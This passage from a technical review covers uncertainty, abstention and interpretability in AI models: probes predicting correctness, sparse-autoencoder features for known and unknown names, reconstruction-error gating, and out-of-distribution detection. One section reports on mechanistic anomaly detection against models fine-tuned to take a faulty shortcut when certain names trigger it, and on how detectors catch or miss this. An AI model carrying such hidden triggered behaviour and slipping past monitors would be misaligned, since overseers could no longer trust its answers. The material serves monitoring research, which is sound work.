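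Moon tried a simpler kind of training on OLMo 3 7B. He fine-tuned it on 2,276 trivia questions, with stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, to answer only if a recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold. The training did not make the model less accurate when it had to answer. But at a threshold of 0.3, which was not in the training data, it answered 17% of questions, compared with 31% at 0.5. A model that had learned the rule would have answered more questions at the lower threshold.

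Training with four thresholds and more examples largely fixed the order. The model then answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It also scored above zero at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds it had not trained on, but not at 0.75.

Neither version was robust to small changes in the prompt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", the share of questions the first version answered at t = 0.75 rose from 1% to over 90%, and the second version answered 93%. The training seems to have tied abstention to particular wording in the prompt.

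Results beyond the training questions were mixed. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, the first version abstained on all 300 questions from SimpleQA Verified, another factual test. This beat the original model, which scored below zero there, but it does not show that the model can tell which answers it knows. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, whose score per question rose from −0.054 to 0.088 at a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training. This was a single training run, so the difference between the two models may be partly chance.

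### Questions that have no right answer

A penalty for errors is designed for questions that the model might get right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range, including questions whose answers nobody knows, that leave out necessary information, or that rest on false premises. They tested 20 language models on 20 datasets and found that larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones.

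They also found that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average. Abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning models were trained on, possibly because nearly every problem in such training has an answer, so the model gains nothing by learning to notice when one is missing. The harm may depend on what the training rewards, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an improvement when the reward favours efficient reasoning.

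Contradictory evidence is another reason to abstain. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested ten models that process video, sound and text together. In a normal example, all three are about the same thing, such as a dog, and answering the question requires knowing a fact about it. They replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. Each question had four possible answers and an option to abstain. The table shows the percentage of questions on which people and some of the models abstained, for the half of the benchmark with computer-generated video and sound.

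| | None replaced | One replaced | Two replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3o-Thinking | 2.0 | 6.1 | 22.6 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

No model matched the human pattern. Gemini 2.5 came closest, with an average gap of about 16 percentage points across the four columns. It abstained more often as contradictions increased, but its confidence hardly changed, with the average probability of its chosen option falling from 99.7% when nothing was replaced to 96.9% when everything was.

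The column for two replacements is harder to judge than the last one, because the three sources may then show three different things and a cautious person might reasonably decline to answer. People probably answered because only the original subject matched one of the options. When all three sources are wrong, failing to abstain is clearly a mistake.

Al Nazi and colleagues report that asking the models to reason step by step brought eight of the ten closer to human rates of abstention. However, average abstention fell both with two sources replaced, from 24% to 19%, which is closer to the human rate, and with all three replaced, from 52% to 45%, which is further from it. Their figures therefore show that the models did not become better at recognising unanswerable cases. Step-by-step reasoning also made most of the models whose token probabilities the researchers could read almost 100% confident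 under every condition. The models tested are older than the leading systems of late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

When a model abstains, "I don't know" may not be the most useful reply. If a question is ambiguous, the model should ask what the user means, and if a fact is missing, it should search for it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* found that even the best models tested did not reliably distinguish between these problems. A model's ability to identify the source of its uncertainty was also not consistently related to its accuracy, so a model that answers more questions correctly may be no better at identifying why it cannot answer the rest.

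In some of these failures, models detect a problem but do not say so. *Knowing but Not Showing* reports that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found the same gap in reasoning models, whose internal states contained information about whether a problem was solvable even when they answered an unsolvable one.

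## Signals from internal activations, and interpretability tools that report their own limits

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally for an input. If they contain information about the model's chances of being right, a second program might read that information directly, whatever the model writes. A language model has a long list of activations for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Programs that interpret activations are analysers too, and most of them also return an answer for any input.

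### Training a probe to predict right answers

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, before it had written any of the answer:

1. Give the model a question and record its activations h in one layer at the question's last token.
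2. Have the model answer, and compare the answer with the known one.
3. Average the activations over the questions that the model got right (μ_right) and over those that it got wrong (μ_wrong).
4. Compute the direction w = μ_right − μ_wrong and the midpoint μ between the two averages.
5. Score a new question by how far its activations lie along that direction:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A question with activations (3.5, 2) scores (1 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.4, which predicts a right answer. One with activations (0.5, 1) scores −1.2, which predicts a wrong one.

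The probe needs one pass over the question, whereas semantic entropy needs about ten sampled answers. About 160 labelled questions were enough for robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540.

The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained every probe on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and tested it on other kinds of questions. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence, and they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of each question's text, produced by a separate model. This classifier can learn which questions tend to be hard, but it has no access to the answering model's activations. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the six models.

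| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier was slightly better on trivia but much worse on most other topics. It had probably learned which trivia topics are hard, which doesn't help with questions about cities or arithmetic. The probe's better transfer suggests that it detects something about the model's own knowledge. On simple arithmetic, however, the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, was a better signal than its probe (0.913 compared with 0.835).

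Some models replied "I don't know" to a few questions, and the researchers counted those replies as wrong. The probe gave these questions very low scores. These low scores raise the AUROC without helping a user, who can already see that the model has declined. The probe's AUROC on the questions that the models did try to answer could therefore be lower than the table shows.

### Why a probe may not transfer

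A model may have information about its likely success on GSM8K, but in a different direction from the one for trivia. The results favour this explanation of the failure over the possibility that a model cannot estimate its success on a long problem before it starts working. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, it worked reasonably well on every dataset, including GSM8K. The directions they found on the narrower datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, except those for cities and birth years. A probe trained on one of these datasets may therefore have learned cues specific to it, such as how famous a person is.

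*What Am I Missing?* (2026) also reports a probe that predicts success on mathematics. Its Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted chance of success) fell from 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. These figures are hard to judge on their own, because if a model solved 80% of its problems, a forecast of 80% for every problem would score 0.16 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

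Training on more than one dataset does not reliably solve the problem. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) adapts probes by adding a trainable prompt to a model whose weights stay fixed. The researchers trained on two question sets and tested on a third. Their method usually beat an ordinary linear probe on familiar questions, but neither transferred robustly to the third set. The researchers suggest that the three sets differ too much in answer format and kinds of error.

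Another approach gives the text to a second model, the observer, and trains a probe on the observer's activations. This lets an operator check answers from a model whose internals are not released. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses this approach to detect answers that their source documents do not support. On a second benchmark, HaluEval, the probes still separated supported from unsupported answers, with scores from 0.837 to 0.943, but the default threshold was even less suitable than on the original benchmark. An operator who changes topic may therefore need new labelled examples to reset the threshold, even when the probe still ranks answers well.

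Part of such a probe's apparent skill can also come from recognising the type of task. Unsupported answers are more common in some tasks than in others, so a probe can improve its overall result by giving higher scores to all answers in those tasks. On the original benchmark, the probe scored 0.894 when all tasks were pooled and 0.859 when the researchers scored each task separately and averaged the results.

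### Features for known and unknown names

A probe finds whatever direction best fits its labels. Another approach starts from directions that someone has already extracted without labels, and then looks for those that track knowledge. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few learned directions:

x ≈ b + Σ_j a_j d_j.

Here b is a fixed starting point, the d_j are directions from a large dictionary, and the a_j are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. Researchers call each direction, with its strength, a feature or latent, and usually label it by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest.

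In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. For each feature, they measured the separation, which is how much more often the feature was active on unknown names than on known ones. A feature active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, for example, has a separation of 0.85 for players. They chose the feature whose lowest separation across the four types of name was highest. They found a feature for known names in the same way.

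The chosen features work across different types of names. The one for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan", on the invented player Wilson Brown and on the film "20 Angry Men". The one for known names is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active on these more often, and the known-name features less often.

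This shows a correlation, so the researchers also changed the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changed. They asked 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2, which sometimes declines to answer for lack of information.

- Adding a multiple of the unknown-name direction to the activations made the smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, decline almost every question. It also declined questions about famous players.
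- Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced the number of refusals. In one example, the model then invented facts about Wilson Brown.
- Altering the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction greatly reduced refusals.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the activation, so they show that the direction can control refusal but not how much it does so in ordinary use. The change to the weights is better evidence of its ordinary role, because it removes something the model normally computes. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

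Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. In later layers, some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) copy facts from the name to the end of the question. These heads attend less to the name when it is unknown, and adding the unknown-name direction to a known name has the same effect.

A feature for recognised names cannot show whether the model can correctly state a particular fact, such as where a player was born. The researchers therefore also looked for features that differ between right and wrong answers on questions the model did not decline. The best one in a small Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on statements that something is undisclosed, such as a police report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

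### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a "can't answer" reply are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. The suppression is strong when a question names a famous athlete, so the model answers, and weak when the name is invented, so it declines.

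Refusing by default helps with unfamiliar inputs because the model needs positive evidence of competence before it answers. An input that activates neither the feature for known names nor the one for unknown names gets a refusal, whereas it would get an answer if refusal depended only on the feature for unknown names.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. The name activates the known-entity features, which suppress the refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that many hallucinations arise this way. This would also fit the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai, although a study of one model doesn't establish the mechanism in another.

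Apart from failures of recognition, a model can answer wrongly even when it can state the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions that ask which of two scientists fits a description. The researchers also asked separately for the fact that rules out the wrong scientist and the fact that fits the right one. In one setting, Claude gave both facts correctly for 76% of the questions but still chose the wrong scientist on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of all its errors, while knowing neither fact accounted for at most 5.5%.

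A signal that tracked only missing facts would therefore have failed to flag most of the errors in that test. It would still have been useful, because Claude's error rate was about 40% on the questions where it lacked at least one of the facts.

### A familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in 2022, concerns how a model reaches an answer, whereas the signals so far concern the model's knowledge. The system records the model's internal activity on trusted examples and flags a new input when the activity behind the model's answer is different, even if the answer looks normal.

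Suppose a model labels sums as correct or incorrect. Normally it adds the numbers, but in some situations it checks only the last digit. It will then rightly accept 17 + 25 = 42, but it will also accept 17 + 25 = 52. A supervisor who sees only the first answer has no reason for concern. Flagging unusual inputs would not help, because 17 + 25 = 42 is an ordinary sum. A sum with much larger numbers might be unusual but cause no problem if the model still adds them properly.

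In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detector's trusted examples were easy questions with names from Alice's group. The test questions deliberately differed from these: they were hard and used names from both groups that were new to the detector. A detector that flags any unfamiliar question would therefore flag all of them, while a good one should flag only those that trigger the shortcut.

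The simplest detectors measured how far the new activations lay from the trusted ones, for example by Mahalanobis distance. Others estimated how much disabling each attention head would change the answer, and compared that pattern of effects with the trusted pattern. The second method comes closer to describing how the model reached its answer.

On average, the best detector fitted to trusted examples alone had an AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test questions reached 0.936 and 0.791. Those questions are available when reviewing a batch of answers afterwards, but not when trying to catch the first bad answer as it occurs. Results differed greatly between tasks. The next table gives the best AUROC for each task, taken from the researchers' summary.

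| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 |

These are best cases, chosen with knowledge of the results, although single detectors sometimes did better. On the hemispheres task, one detector that used the unlabelled test questions reached 1.000 for Mistral and 0.622 for Llama. Llama's best cases were poor on everything except arithmetic. On three of the tasks, Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, but detection was still weak. The population task was also accidentally unfair, because the right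 answer was "true" for every trusted question and "false" for every test question.

The detectors found the shortcut about as well when it gave the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. Mistral's best detector had an AUROC of 0.860 for right answers and 0.836 for wrong ones. The method is meant to do this, since a right answer doesn't reveal that the shortcut produced it. However, the detectors may have been responding to the name in the prompt and not the calculation. Detection was easier in an earlier version of the task that used only the names Alice and Bob, and it generally got harder when the researchers added more names. New names make it harder to rely on a particular word, but the activations might still represent "a Bob-like character", a cue that a real anomaly may not provide.

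Using several detectors together did not help much, because most of them succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The results of a detector based on SAE features correlated at 0.99 with those of plain Mahalanobis distance. Detectors based on disabling attention heads were less similar, at 0.60, but simply combining them with the others brought no improvement. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may serve as weak detectors where mistakes do little harm, but are not ready for cases where a single miss is serious.

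### When a sparse autoencoder reads foreign activations

An SAE is fitted to the activations from one set of inputs. If someone applies it to activations from other inputs, it still returns a few active features with their usual labels. Unlike a probe, an SAE also returns a reconstruction of the activation, which anyone can compare with the original.

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). For an activation x with reconstruction x̃, and a training mean μ, it is

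FVU(x) = ‖x̃ − x‖² / ‖x − μ‖².

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the squared error of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) by the squared error of always guessing the mean, whatever the input. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, 1 means it is no better than guessing the mean, and anything above 1 means it is worse.

Suppose each activation has three numbers and the training mean is (2, 2, 0). Only the first two numbers varied in training, so the sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no direction for the third.

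| Activation x | Reconstruction x̃ | Squared error of SAE | Squared error of mean | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: (5, 6, 0) | (5, 5, 0) | 1 | 25 | 0.04 |
| Foreign: (2, 3, 4) | (4, 3, 0) | 20 | 17 | 1.18 |
| Foreign: (6, 5, 0) | (6, 5, 0) | 0 | 25 | 0 |

In the second row, the SAE obviously fails. It omits the third number and gets the first one wrong by activating an irrelevant feature. The third row is a foreign input whose activation happens to lie where the SAE works well, so FVU gives no warning. Computing FVU requires no labels or examples of foreign inputs, but it measures only how well the dictionary covers the activation.

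### Switching off steering when reconstruction fails

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used FVU to decide when to trust an SAE. Their method improves the image classifier CLIP, which compares an image's activation with those of the class names. It strengthens the SAE features that are active on the image and adds the resulting change to the activation, a technique called steering. The steered activation is

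x + α(x − b) + α(x̃ − x),

where α sets the strength and b is close to the training mean. The second term exaggerates whatever distinguishes the image from an average one, which is the intended effect. The third is the SAE's reconstruction error. Its length relative to the second term is about √FVU, so it is 20% as long in the first row of the table above and 108% as long in the second.

To test this, the researchers trained one SAE on three image collections: CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and the bird photographs of CUB-200. They then applied it to those three and six others. Their gate skips steering for any image whose FVU exceeds a threshold set from unlabelled CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images. The table shows percentage accuracy with the strictest gate, whose threshold was the 90th percentile of FVU on those training images.

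| Images | No steering | Steering all | With gate | Share steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07 | 64.63 | 64.27 | 99.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64 | 59.73 | 59.29 | 85.0% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 51.76 | 48.81 | 51.76 | 0.0% |
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 18.57 | 24.87 | 0.0% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 51.79 | 45.78 | 51.80 | 0.1% |
| Flowers | 63.70 | 64.11 | 63.70 | 0.1% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 78.53 | 79.72 | 78.44 | 2.3% |
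| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 31.61 | 30.76 | 30.39 | 54.2% |

The gate prevented large losses on aircraft and scenes but gave up small gains on flowers and everyday objects. FVU does not measure whether an input came from outside the SAE's training data. The birds were in that data, yet their average FVU was 1.93, perhaps because the two other collections dominated the training. Steering harmed results on the birds, so the gate was right to treat them as outside the SAE's competence.

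The gate failed on satellite images. It allowed steering on over half of them, and accuracy was 1.2 points lower than without steering. Looser gates allowed steering on more of the images, and accuracy was within about 0.2 points of the unsteered result. When the researchers trained a separate SAE on satellite images, steering raised accuracy to 34.65%. The general SAE evidently reconstructed many of these images well enough to pass the gate, but its features didn't help classify them.

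Small differences in these results deserve little weight. On CIFAR-100, the strictest gate changed the treatment of only 0.07% of the images, which could change accuracy by at most 0.07 points. The reported accuracies differ by 0.36 points, probably because they come from different steering settings. This does not affect the results for aircraft and scenes, where the differences are about 6 points.

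### Sparse features as an out-of-distribution detector

Instead of the reconstruction error, one can use the pattern of active features. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train an SAE on each of several layers of an ImageNet classifier. For every class c and layer l, they store the average feature strengths μ_{c,l} of the training images. When a new image arrives and the classifier assigns it to class ĉ, the score is the average over layers of the cosine similarity

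s_l = z_l · μ_{ĉ,l} / (‖z_l‖ ‖μ_{ĉ,l}‖),

where z_l is the list of the image's own feature strengths. A low score marks the image as foreign. If the classifier labels an X-ray "spider web", for example, the method checks whether the X-ray activates the same features as real spider webs, in early layers as well as late ones.

The method, SAID, is similar to the feature distances described earlier, but it uses sparse features and several layers. For each of two networks, the table compares SAID's AUROC with that of one established score. ViM, the comparison for ResNet-50, combines features with logits.

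| Foreign images | Transformer: Mahalanobis | Transformer: SAID | ResNet-50: ViM | ResNet-50: SAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.652 | 0.643 |
| NINCO | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.787 | 0.784 |
| Textures | 0.893 | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.938 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| COVID-19 medical images | 0.926 | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.976 |
| Average of all eight sets | 0.894 | 0.924 | 0.893 | 0.896 |

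With the transformer, SAID cut the average FPR@95 from 35.2% to 26.4%. Most of the gain came from textures, digits and medical images, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. On SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs, the gain was only about one point. With ResNet-50, SAID was not meaningfully better than ViM.

Using several layers helped on every dataset. Textures and artificially corrupted photographs were easiest to detect in early layers, while NINCO was easiest in the last one. This is plausible because a classifier's later layers can discard blur or grain that does not affect the label. The sparse features may matter less than the choice of layers. A nearest-neighbour score gained even more than SAID from extra layers, including when it used ordinary activations, although SAID's final results were still better. SAID also stores only one average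 per class and layer, whereas the nearest-neighbour score must store and search a large set of training images.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

FVU measures how much of an activation an SAE misses, but not whether the missing part affects the model's answer. Attribution graphs address this for one prompt at a time by showing which features influenced which others between the prompt and the output. Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to find the default refusal.

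*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) replaces some of a model's components with a simpler network made of interpretable features. The replacement is only approximate, so the method adds an error node at each layer and token to hold the difference between the real component's output and the replacement's. With these nodes included, the contributions in the resulting graph add up to what the original model computed for a given prompt. The graph shows an error node's effects but not what produced it.

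Suppose the features in a graph add 6 to the logit of the answer "basketball" and the error nodes add 4. Then 40% of the direct support for the answer is unexplained. If the error nodes added only 0.1, the features would account for nearly all of the support, even if the reconstruction were poor in ways that do not affect this answer. But if one error node adds 5 and another subtracts 5, their total is zero even though both are important, so a reader should add up their absolute values instead.

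An error node thus shows how much an explanation leaves out, but only for the components that the simpler network replaces. The graph takes the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, directly from the model without explaining them. If the important question is why the model moved information from one token to another, the graph can omit the answer even when its error nodes are small.

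### Do the labels still hold?

A low FVU or a small error node shows that the features add up to nearly the original activation, but their labels may still be wrong for the input. Suppose a feature responds to thin lines that spread from a centre, and all the training images with such lines show spider webs. Someone labelling the feature from those images will call it "spiders on a web". An X-ray with a similar pattern can activate the feature, and the SAE may reconstruct the X-ray's activation almost perfectly even though the label is wrong.

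Karmacharya and colleagues provide some evidence that this happens. They had GPT-5.5 label each feature from the ImageNet images that activated it most. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the labels of each image's strongest features applied to that image, for 200 ImageNet images, 200 from unfamiliar categories and 200 with covariate shift. The labels fitted the ImageNet images better than either of the other groups, and the gap was larger in later layers, where features tend to be more abstract. GPT-5.5 was judging its own labels and was told to reject a label only if it clearly did not apply, so it may have accepted some poor labels in all three groups.

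The labelling step gives the model no way to abstain. The prompt contains three features with their descriptions, such as "white and brown dogs", followed by a sentence for the model to complete, "the main thing this neuron does is find". A feature whose images have nothing in common therefore gets a description like any other.

A tool could let the labeller reply "no clear pattern", and then test each label it does give. A second model would receive only the label and predict which held-out images activate the feature. If its predictions were poor, the tool would withhold the label. This would remove labels that fail on every kind of image, but "spiders on a web" would pass because it predicts activations well on ImageNet. Testing the label on X-rays would reveal the problem, but only if someone had thought of X-rays beforehand.

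The tool could also use a score such as SAID to withhold all labels from any image that looks foreign. With the transformer and a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, it would still display labels for 48% of the images in NINCO, a dataset with no objects that the classifier learned to name.
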